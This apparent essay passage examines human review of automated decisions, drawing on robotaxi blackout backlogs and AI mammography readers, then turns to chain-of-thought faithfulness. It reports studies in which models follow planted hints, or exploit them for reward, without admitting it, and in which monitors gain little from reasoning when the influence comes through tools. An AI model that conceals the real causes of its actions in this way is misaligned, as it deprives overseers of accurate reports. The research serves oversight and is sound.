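AI agents can have the same gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. A company can have a second model check every action and still lose its database if the tool call runs while the model's objection only goes into a log, or onto a dashboard that most of the company's teams never installed. Boeing had to separate its alert from the optional display to make the alert standard, and an agent's software should likewise hold a disputed action whether or not anybody is watching.

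### When every car asks at once

A pilot on flight 447 faced many signals in a single emergency, whereas the remote staff of a driverless-car company can receive many copies of one simple question.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may request confirmation of its choice from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and they had worked during smaller outages.

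The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives more detail in its account of a March 2026 public hearing. More than 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. At least three got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge of routine questions also slowed Waymo's answers to urgent ones on its hotline for emergency crews.

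Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car stopped when unsure and asked for help, as its makers usually intend. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

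Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't calculate how close the system normally runs to its limit. A hypothetical fleet shows how ample spare capacity can run out.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten remote workers. Each car sends a request once every 100 minutes on average, and each answer takes 30 seconds. About 10 requests arrive per minute, and the workers can answer 20. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600, and hardly any car will have to wait.

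Then the power fails in a district with 400 of the cars, and each now asks at every dark traffic light. If all 400 reach their first dark light together, the staff need 400/20 = 20 minutes to answer them. Each car that gets an answer drives for five minutes, meets another dark light and rejoins the queue, so the queue never clears. In the long run, each of these cars waits more than 20 minutes for every five it drives. A car elsewhere in the city with an unrelated question waits just as long if the staff answer in order of arrival.

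The 400 cars would make 80 requests a minute in addition to the ordinary ones, so the company would need more than 40 workers instead of ten to keep up. A test with ten cars in a blackout wouldn't have revealed this shortage, because they would make only two requests a minute. The trigger fails because the company chose its staffing on the assumption that cars become uncertain independently, but one event makes all the cars uncertain at once.

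Hiring enough staff for the worst day would be expensive, and most of the extra workers would normally have nothing to do. But all 400 cars in the example are sending essentially the same request. One worker could answer it for the whole district by instructing the cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops without requesting confirmation. Waymo did something similar when it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. A shared answer removes the queue, but a wrong one endangers 400 cars instead of one, so it needs more care than a single confirmation would get.

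The order in which stranded cars get help also matters. Waymo told the hearing that it had set up a form of triage for operational problems. An analysis by Stanford CIS noted that some of the stranded cars were blocking other robotaxis, so particular cars might have to be moved first. That is hard for a remote-assistance system that treats each car as a separate case.

The backlog resembles the mass stop of AI agents that Christiano had warned about. The harm from such a stop depends on what the agents were doing. The agent in the disk example can wait an hour with little loss because an old database only takes up space, whereas a stopped car blocks the street. An agent halfway through moving a company's payments to a new system may be more like the car, and its designers would need to find a safe point for it to pause.

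### Two readers for every mammogram

Cancer screening has used disagreement as a trigger for further review since long before AI could read X-rays. In many countries outside the United States, two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, where further readers decide. Others also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. In Germany, one suspicious reading leads to a consensus conference between the two original readers and a head radiologist.

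The practice works well among people. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 mammograms from Denmark, found that the first reader alone caught 63.7% of cancers, while double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%. Both methods correctly cleared about 98% of the women without cancer. The second reader finds more cancers, and arbitration removes most of the extra false alarms.

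An AI system can replace the second reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with Google's system on the records of 45,602 women at two NHS centres. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer in the 39 months after screening. Where the AI system and the original first reader disagreed, pairs drawn from 22 trained readers arbitrated the case as they would at work. The same readers also re-arbitrated the cases that had gone to arbitration after the original two human readings. The study did not affect the women's care.

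The results show both factors of the formula for harm prevented, the catch rate and the share that the reviewer stops:

| | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of those still recalled after arbitration | 86% | 75% |
| Cancers recalled in the end | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer flagged by at least one reader | 8.7% | 11.8% |
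| Women without cancer recalled in the end | 3.5% | 3.2% |

The low figures for cancer are normal for such a long follow-up, because they count tumours that surfaced up to three years later and may have been barely visible at screening. The AI system flagged many of these early. When it was added, the share of cancers flagged rose by almost ten percentage points, but arbitration reduced the gain to 1.2 points, which chance could explain.

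The arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer, but they had reasons to doubt it. In 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location, it had marked the wrong place, and in another 20 it had marked harmless places as well as the right one. About 93% of the cases that reached arbitration were cancer-free, and the arbitrators correctly dismissed 74% of the AI system's false alarms. So even trained people with enough time lost most of the AI system's gain in cancer detection.

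A simulation can miss this loss. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied the same AI system at five NHS services, including data from the two centres. When they simulated the arbitration, replacing the second reader with AI increased cancer detection by about 18%. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues measured a change from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers detected per 1,000 women.

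The reduction in workload was clearer. The number of ordinary readings fell by 46%, even after counting the cases that the AI system couldn't process. But arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, and they more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. However, a centre with few people qualified to arbitrate could develop a backlog of cases awaiting arbitration.

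### An alert after the first opinion

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German design that returns the disagreement to the same radiologist. In the study, 119 radiologists at 12 sites could choose to read with AI support. The radiologist first judged the images without seeing any suspicious areas marked by the software. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious but the AI system classified the case as highly suspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

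This happened 2,233 times among 260,739 women. The radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all cancers found in that group. They spent a median of 99 seconds on cases with a highly suspicious AI result, compared with 16 seconds on cases the software had tagged as normal.

How often a disagreement revealed cancer also depended on whether the radiologist or the AI system had flagged the case. Radiologists sent 8,032 cases to a consensus conference although the AI system had tagged them as normal, and only 20 were cancer. That is about one in 400, compared with one in 11 when the AI system flagged a case that a radiologist had read as normal. A system that treated both kinds of disagreement alike would use most of its reviewers' time on the kind that rarely finds cancer.

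Overall, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, and the AI group had a slightly lower recall rate. These figures are adjusted for differences between the groups, but the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study can't rule out every other explanation the way a randomised trial could.

### Routing by risk score

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. It used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each examination, not to escalate disagreements, although its results are often cited as evidence for AI as a second reader. The AI system gave each examination a risk score before any radiologist looked at it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those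 with high scores to two. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The trial's main results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading in 105,915 women (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). They counted interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection and workload figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, cited in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

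| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Screen-reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It narrowly succeeded, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The rise in the share of cancers caught is less likely to be due to chance. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though the researchers report this only as a descriptive result.

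MASAI is therefore strong evidence that a risk score can be used to decide which cases need a second person. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from this routing and how much from the help in finding suspicious areas, because every woman in the AI group received both. ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial, is closer evidence on disagreement. It replaced one of two radiologists with AI. The radiologist and AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, but the result was compatible with no difference.

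### Learning when to trust the score

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) introduced with Google Research, decides case by case whether to accept an AI system's reading or leave the case to clinicians. It is a form of learning to defer that works with an existing AI system. To set it up, a hospital needs the AI system's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion, and whether the patient had the disease for each of a set of past cases. CoDoC uses this data to learn at which scores the AI system is more reliable than the clinicians. For example, the AI system might be more reliable at very low scores but less reliable in the middle of the range.

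On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested, compared with using either the AI system or the clinicians alone.

These results were calculated from old records, and Google DeepMind described the setting as hypothetical. The clinicians had read every case, in the usual mix of simple and difficult ones. If they received only the cases that CoDoC deferred, they would see far fewer simple ones and would know that the AI system was in doubt. They might then judge the cases better or worse. The test by Warren and colleagues shows how much can change when real people make the final decision.

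### Why screening handles escalation better

The three settings differ most obviously in how much time they allow for a handover. At the two London services where Kelly and colleagues ran the AI system on new cases, a mammogram waited a median of two days for its first human reader, so another day for arbitration does the woman little harm. The crew of flight 447 had to diagnose a fault while the aircraft kept moving, and a stalled robotaxi did damage for as long as it waited.

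The people who receive the cases also specialise in this judgment, seeing hundreds of mammograms a week, and they can use evidence that the first check did not. In the test by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators could often compare a woman's mammograms with her earlier ones, which the AI system doesn't analyse. This may have led them to dismiss some early tumours that looked unchanged. But it also gave them a basis for their own decision, which the pilots didn't have with invalid speed readings and a warning that came and went.

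Outcomes matter just as much, because they let a programme notice that its settings are wrong. Kelly and colleagues chose their alarm threshold using mammograms from 2016. When they deployed the system in 2023, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, more than twice the first human readers' rates. They noticed after about two weeks and raised the threshold, which brought the rates down to 6.7% and 10.0%. A service can see its recall rate at once, but it learns about missed cancers only years later.

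The contrast between the fields is somewhat less sharp than it looks, because investigators write long reports about the handovers that end in a crash, whereas a screening trial counts every case. Most handovers in aviation may also go well, as they did for the 13 crews who kept their aircraft under control. The three fields also differ in many other ways, so nobody can tell from comparing them how much of the success in screening comes from time, training or known outcomes.

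A company that runs AI agents can create some of these conditions. If the software holds every deletion until a person has decided, the reviewer has time, much as a radiologist does. Finding out the outcomes takes more effort. Screening programmes discover the cancers that both readers missed by following the women they did not recall. A company could likewise randomly sample the deletions that no model questioned and ask the owners, while the backups still exist, whether anyone needed the data.

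## What a justification is, and whether it gives the real reasons

A radiologist who arbitrates a disputed mammogram can study the image itself, but someone reviewing an agent's action may see little more than a command and the agent's reasons for it. How useful those reasons are depends partly on whether they produced the decision.

A justification gives grounds for accepting a decision, whereas an explanation identifies what caused it. Suppose a bank may refuse any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, but its model has learned from old decisions to refuse people from certain postcodes. The model refuses Maria because of her postcode. Her debt payments also happen to be 45% of her income. A separate program then searches the bank's rules for one that fits, and writes to tell Maria that the bank refused the loan because of her debts.

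The statement about her debts is true, and the bank was entitled to refuse on that ground. But the debts did not affect the decision. The model would have refused Maria even if her payments had been 10% of her income, and it would have approved her with the same debts if she had lived at another address. The letter therefore gives a valid justification for the refusal but a false explanation of it. A reason that someone finds afterwards and presents as the cause is a rationalization. Because of this one, Maria may spend two years paying off her debts, apply again and be refused again.

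Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the same distinction using terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason moves someone to act, and a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because he wants to know whether he has a contagious disease and can't be bothered to see his doctor. His reason explains why he gave blood but doesn't justify it, since his blood could put other people at risk and a doctor's test would not.

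### Trust without understanding

*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) sets a strict standard for machines. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and also explains its activities in terms of them. Langley's example is a driver who runs red lights to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and afterwards explains that saving a life took priority over traffic law.

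Langley requires an agent to make its decisions in a way that people can inspect, so a plausible story composed afterward doesn't count as an explanation. This requirement excludes opaque policies learned from large training sets. The letter to Maria and nearly every agent that runs on a language model fail to meet it.

Babic and colleagues think that nobody can meet such a standard with large models. They criticise LIME, a widely used program for explaining single decisions of a complex model. If a model rejects a loan applicant, for example, LIME fits a simple linear formula that gives the same result for that applicant, then uses the formula to report that a higher income would have secured the loan. The formula matches the model only near that applicant's case, as a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. The next applicant therefore gets a different formula,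 and the model uses neither formula to decide.

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if they can't readily understand it. Patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials have tested it and regulators have approved it. An appeals judge checks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without asking whether they were the real reasons. Understanding can even destroy trust, as it would if a transparent rule for allocating organs turned out to penalise patients who drive red sports cars.

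Maria's bank is a problem for this conclusion. Suppose its model predicts defaults well, and every refusal letter cites a rule that the applicant broke. The system then looks both reliable and justifiable. But anyone who relied on the letters would wrongly expect Maria to get the loan once her debts fall. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that an appeals judge would care about evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. Even if the trial judge's written opinion is flawless, the bribe shows that the judge's decisions depend on something the opinions leave out.

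Babic and colleagues have a partial answer, because a justification in their sense can cover the pattern of outcomes as well as a single decision. An auditor who compared many applicants could discover the effect of the postcode. But when an agent is about to delete a production database for the first time, there is no such pattern to examine. Babic and colleagues also want people to give the justifications, doubt that software should, and acknowledge that decision-makers can produce false ones. Their argument therefore gives little support to a module in which the model that made a decision also writes the justification for it.

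The comparison with appeals courts is also limited because, in the American appeals it draws on, the higher court normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them. A reviewer who accepted the facts as given in the disk example would have approved the deletion.

### Four kinds of justification module

The simplest module is the language model itself. It takes the user's request, whatever the agent has read and the proposed action as input, and writes free text. A reasoning model writes some of this text before it acts, as a chain of thought that works through the problem step by step. It can also write a short defence afterwards. This works for any task that a model can discuss, but nothing in the software ensures that the text matches the computation that produced the action. Many researchers still treat chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability*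 (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

In *Think Before You Act*, an agent must check rules before each consequential action. Software looks up the rules that apply to the agent, its workflow and the current circumstances, and adds them to the agent's instructions. The agent then outputs "proceed", "self-correct" or "escalate", together with the rules it consulted and its reasoning, and the software stores this output. In a test on a supermarket supply chain, an agent that intended to place a $45,000 order escalated, citing a rule that orders above $10,000 need a person's approval.

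The software supplied the rules, so it can accurately log which ones the agent had, but it can't show that the rules determined the decision. The agents decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs. In the other two, one of which involved the $45,000 order, they had the right rules and described the conflict correctly but still reached the wrong conclusion. All 40 records were complete, so an auditor who checked only whether each record cited the right rules would have missed both errors.

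Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design in which the reasons come from the decision procedure itself. Their example is a rover that inspects steel drums of nuclear waste. A logical planner stores beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and uses them to choose among plans written by engineers. An explainer program receives the same information and records which belief triggered which plan. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the explainer finds in its record the obstacle that made the planner change course.

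An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint that is too close to a drum. The explainer makes the planner run its decision procedure on that instruction without moving the rover, and reports the rule that blocked it. The planner decides by following the logical steps in this procedure, so a complete record of them gives the real reason. Engineers can also run a program called a model checker to prove that the planner's decisions always have a stated property. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

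The guarantee covers the planner but not the information it receives. A neural network may interpret the rover's camera images, and if it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the explainer will accurately report a false belief. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigator questioning a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. The car's first answer is that another car was close behind. The investigator learns only after further questions that the image software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was carrying packages.

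To answer such questions, each part of the system needs its own record and its own explainer. Full records take a lot of storage, and engineers have to protect them from tampering. Explaining why the car didn't do something else is even harder, because the record must include alternatives or the explainer must reconstruct them.

Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a module for legal work that takes a claim made by a language model and searches trusted documents for relevant passages. A classifier then sorts the passages into support for the claim and evidence against it, and the lawyer sees both and decides. The module does not try to recover the model's reasons for making the claim. Wehnert acknowledges that the search can miss a decisive passage and that the classifier can sort one wrongly. In the disk example, such a module could show the test server's log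 in support of deletion and the production database's log against it.

| Module | Input | Output | Faithful by construction? | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes its reasons | request, material read, proposed action | free text | no | any task a model can discuss |
| Agent cites rules | proposed action, applicable rules | decision, rules consulted, reasoning | only the software's log of rules supplied | work for which someone has written rules |
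| Planner replays its decision | beliefs, plans, a person's question | the belief or rule that chose or blocked a plan | yes, for the planner's choice | tasks that engineers can express as beliefs and plans |
| Search supplies evidence | a claim, trusted documents | sources for and against | does not try to give causes | claims that the documents cover |

The replaying planner is faithful, but at the expense of handling only a narrow range of tasks. An agent cleaning up unfamiliar servers will meet situations that nobody wrote a plan for. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) attributes a compromise to Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a program and running the program produces the answer. The program does cause the answer, but the model may have translated the question badly for reasons that nobody can see. Open-ended tasks often can't be translated into a program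 at all.

### The hint test

Since most agents justify themselves in free text, researchers have tried to measure how often that text leaves out a real cause. The most common method works as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, such as B.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to D.
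4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

If 100 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 40 of them, the rate is 40%.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) established the approach before today's reasoning models existed. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, which changed the final answers but didn't appear in any of the chains of thought.

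According to Young, when Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

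Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the average acknowledgment rate was 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

The results depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the main result, Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method searched for phrases such as "professor said", counted any match as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

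| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

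The chains nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases the judge found no sign that the answer relied on the professor's opinion. A reader of such a chain would know about the hint but might still think the model had rejected it.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless the hint and the judge stay the same. The rate can also vary greatly with the kind of hint. Young cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

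### Between the thinking and the stated reasons

A reviewer may see only the model's final answer, without the thinking that came before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched both the thinking and the answer for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases, the words appeared in the thinking but not in the answer. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times, and none of those answers contained such a word.

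A module that passed on only the visible answer would thus lose about 63% of the acknowledgments in the thinking. The true loss may be smaller, because the search counted words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily occur by accident in thousands of words of thinking. A short answer to a multiple-choice question also has little room to describe influences.

Tests that put hints in the user's message are a poor model of an agent's work, because agents get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt revealed which side the user would prefer. This information appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material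 such as emails.

Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models' reasoning included this less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user message, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. Among the same answers, it was also less common for all 15 models when they had to infer the information from raw material.

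They also report the share of all answers that matched the preference without stating such a decision. If half of a model's answers match and 40% of those state it, the share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 30%. The reported share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Some of these answers may have matched by chance, since a model that ignored the preference could still pick the same side. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue, but a model that ignores tool results more often would still look less open about them.

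Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When the prompt told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information, the gap between user messages and tool results narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about the user's message. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

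Reading the reasoning also helped monitors very little. GPT-5.6-Luna detected which answers had followed the preference with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Adding the reasoning to the visible answer improved this by 0.01 to 0.02 for user messages and made no detectable difference for tool results. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, improved by 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. The agent in the disk example learned about "orders-copy" by reading a log through a tool, the situation in which these models disclosed least.

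### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts an incomplete account as a false one. A model's computation involves a vast number of simultaneous influences, and any readable text has to omit most of them. The reasoning can leave out the professor and still contain steps that led to the answer.

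They took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer then changed, the chain had affected it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain without appearing in it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write weak arguments for D, which might then lead it to choose D.

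Repeated sampling gave more evidence. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in n samples and mentions the hint in c of them. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 20 samples, 4 of which mention the hint, a reader who sees one sample has a 20% chance of finding out, and a reader who sees five has a 72% chance. For the professor hint, one small Gemma model reached almost 90% with 16 samples. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, extra samples made little difference, so incompleteness doesn't account for all the silence.

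The distinction between compression and concealment matters less to a reviewer than to a theorist, because a reviewer who reads a single justification that leaves out the postcode can't tell which occurred in Maria's case. Running the module several times and comparing the reasons would be an easy precaution, though Zaman and Srivastava tested mainly small models on short questions.

The test also covers only the minority of cases in which the model switches its answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite the cue 67% to 76% of the time, and many still didn't mention the cue. Newer models may switch even less. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 used such cues much less than earlier models, which made the test less informative, but the post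 argues that the method still mostly works.

Models also misreport their reasoning without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions that took an illogical shortcut without admitting it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own solutions in a separate session, it identified an illogical step in all 13 solutions that people had confirmed contained such shortcuts. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models know about their errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so it may have graded too harshly.

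### When a model needs its reasoning

A model can adopt a professor's opinion without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to use a clue that takes ten steps of arithmetic to decode. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, bases its reply to the hint studies on this difference. It asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, which is a lower bar than a complete account of every influence. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model could use a clue only by reasoning in text, the text almost always gave an automated monitor enough information to detect that the model had used it.

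*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extended such tests in October to eleven models and added four kinds of encoded clue to the original arithmetic. The models mostly wrote out their reasoning even when they could have decoded the clue silently. But the point at which a clue became too hard to decode silently differed from model to model, and it didn't always follow the researchers' ranking of difficulty. A company therefore can't conclude from the task alone that its agent must write out its reasoning, and it would have to repeat the measurement for each new model. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) warns that monitoring can fail even when a model does have to write out its reasoning.

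To find out whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers have to change the reasoning, not just read it, and see whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it.

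An engineer could do this in the disk example by replacing "no application has connected in 90 days" with "thousands of applications connected this morning" and letting the agent continue. If the agent still proposed the deletion, the sentence about connections probably hadn't affected its decision. If it stopped, the sentence had affected the decision, but other influences that the agent never wrote down could have affected it too.

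Researchers are also trying to identify the causes of a model's output from its internal activity. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate this activity at each word into a readable account, then train a classifier on features of these accounts to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. Such methods need access to the model's internals.

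### Which uses need the real reasons

Maria needs a faithful explanation to know what would change the bank's decision. An accident investigator needs one to prevent the next accident, and a regulator needs one to establish whether a bank discriminates. A company also needs one if it plans to give an agent more freedom because the agent's reasons have been good so far, since reasons that played no part in past decisions don't predict future ones. A language model's free-text explanation is too unreliable on its own for these purposes. Changing one input, such as Maria's postcode, and rerunning the decision gives better evidence.

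A monitor doesn't need to know every cause of an agent's action to detect misconduct. It needs only enough text to raise an alarm, and the agent is more likely to write such text when its plan takes many steps of reasoning. But a harmless-looking chain of thought doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, particularly when what influenced the agent came through a tool.

A reviewer who has to approve or refuse a single action may not need to know the agent's motives. In the disk example, the justification was probably faithful, since the agent proposed the deletion because of the log it had read. But the justification was false, and the reviewer could find that out only by checking the right log. Better insight into the agent's reasoning would only have confirmed that the agent believed what it said.

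A reviewer can rely on a justification without knowing the agent's real reasons if the reviewer can check the claims against a source the agent doesn't control, and if the claims together are sufficient to permit the action. Otherwise, an agent proposing to delete a database could offer true statements that don't justify the deletion, such as that the disk is full and the database is large. The company can write the conditions down in advance. It might require that no application has connected to the database in 90 days, that someone has successfully restored a backup, and that the owner agrees. If a reviewer confirms all of them, the deletion is acceptable whatever led the agent to propose it. The approval covers only that database, so the agent has to meet the same conditions again to delete another.

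## Whether justifications help people catch errors

Reading a justification is much easier than checking its claims against an independent source, and a reviewer who finds it plausible may see no need to check. The fourth premise is that the justification helps the reviewer find the error. To test this, researchers have to compare how many errors people catch with and without a justification.

### How accuracy can rise while safety falls

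Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them wrong. Without justifications, the reviewer rejects 50% of the wrong actions and 20% of the right ones. With justifications, the reviewer becomes more trusting and rejects 35% of the wrong actions and 8% of the right ones.

| | Without justifications | With justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions rejected, of 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Right actions rejected, of 900 | 180 | 72 |
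| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 863 (86%) |
| Share of wrong actions missed | 50% | 65% |

Accuracy rises because the reviewer now approves more of the right actions, which are nine times as common as wrong ones. The reviewer makes 108 fewer needless rejections but lets 15 more wrong actions through. If a wrong action does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless rejection (108/15), the justifications have made the system worse. A reviewer who approved everything would be 90% accurate without catching any errors, so an experiment that reports only accuracy can't show whether justifications make reviewers safer.

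### Experiments with explained advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a similar split. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Each suggestion came with what the researchers called an explanation, a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. A careful reader could spot the error because the list left out an ingredient visible in the picture.

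Some participants had to choose an answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to replace.

| | All meals | Meals with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with explanation and extra effort | 57% | 27% |

In one experiment, suggestions with explanations made people more accurate overall, but when a suggestion was wrong, people did far worse than those who had no help. Requiring extra effort recovered a little under half of that loss without lowering overall accuracy. The three ways of requiring effort did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for making people think than for having them decide before they see the suggestion. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced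 overreliance most, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may choose a less safe one.

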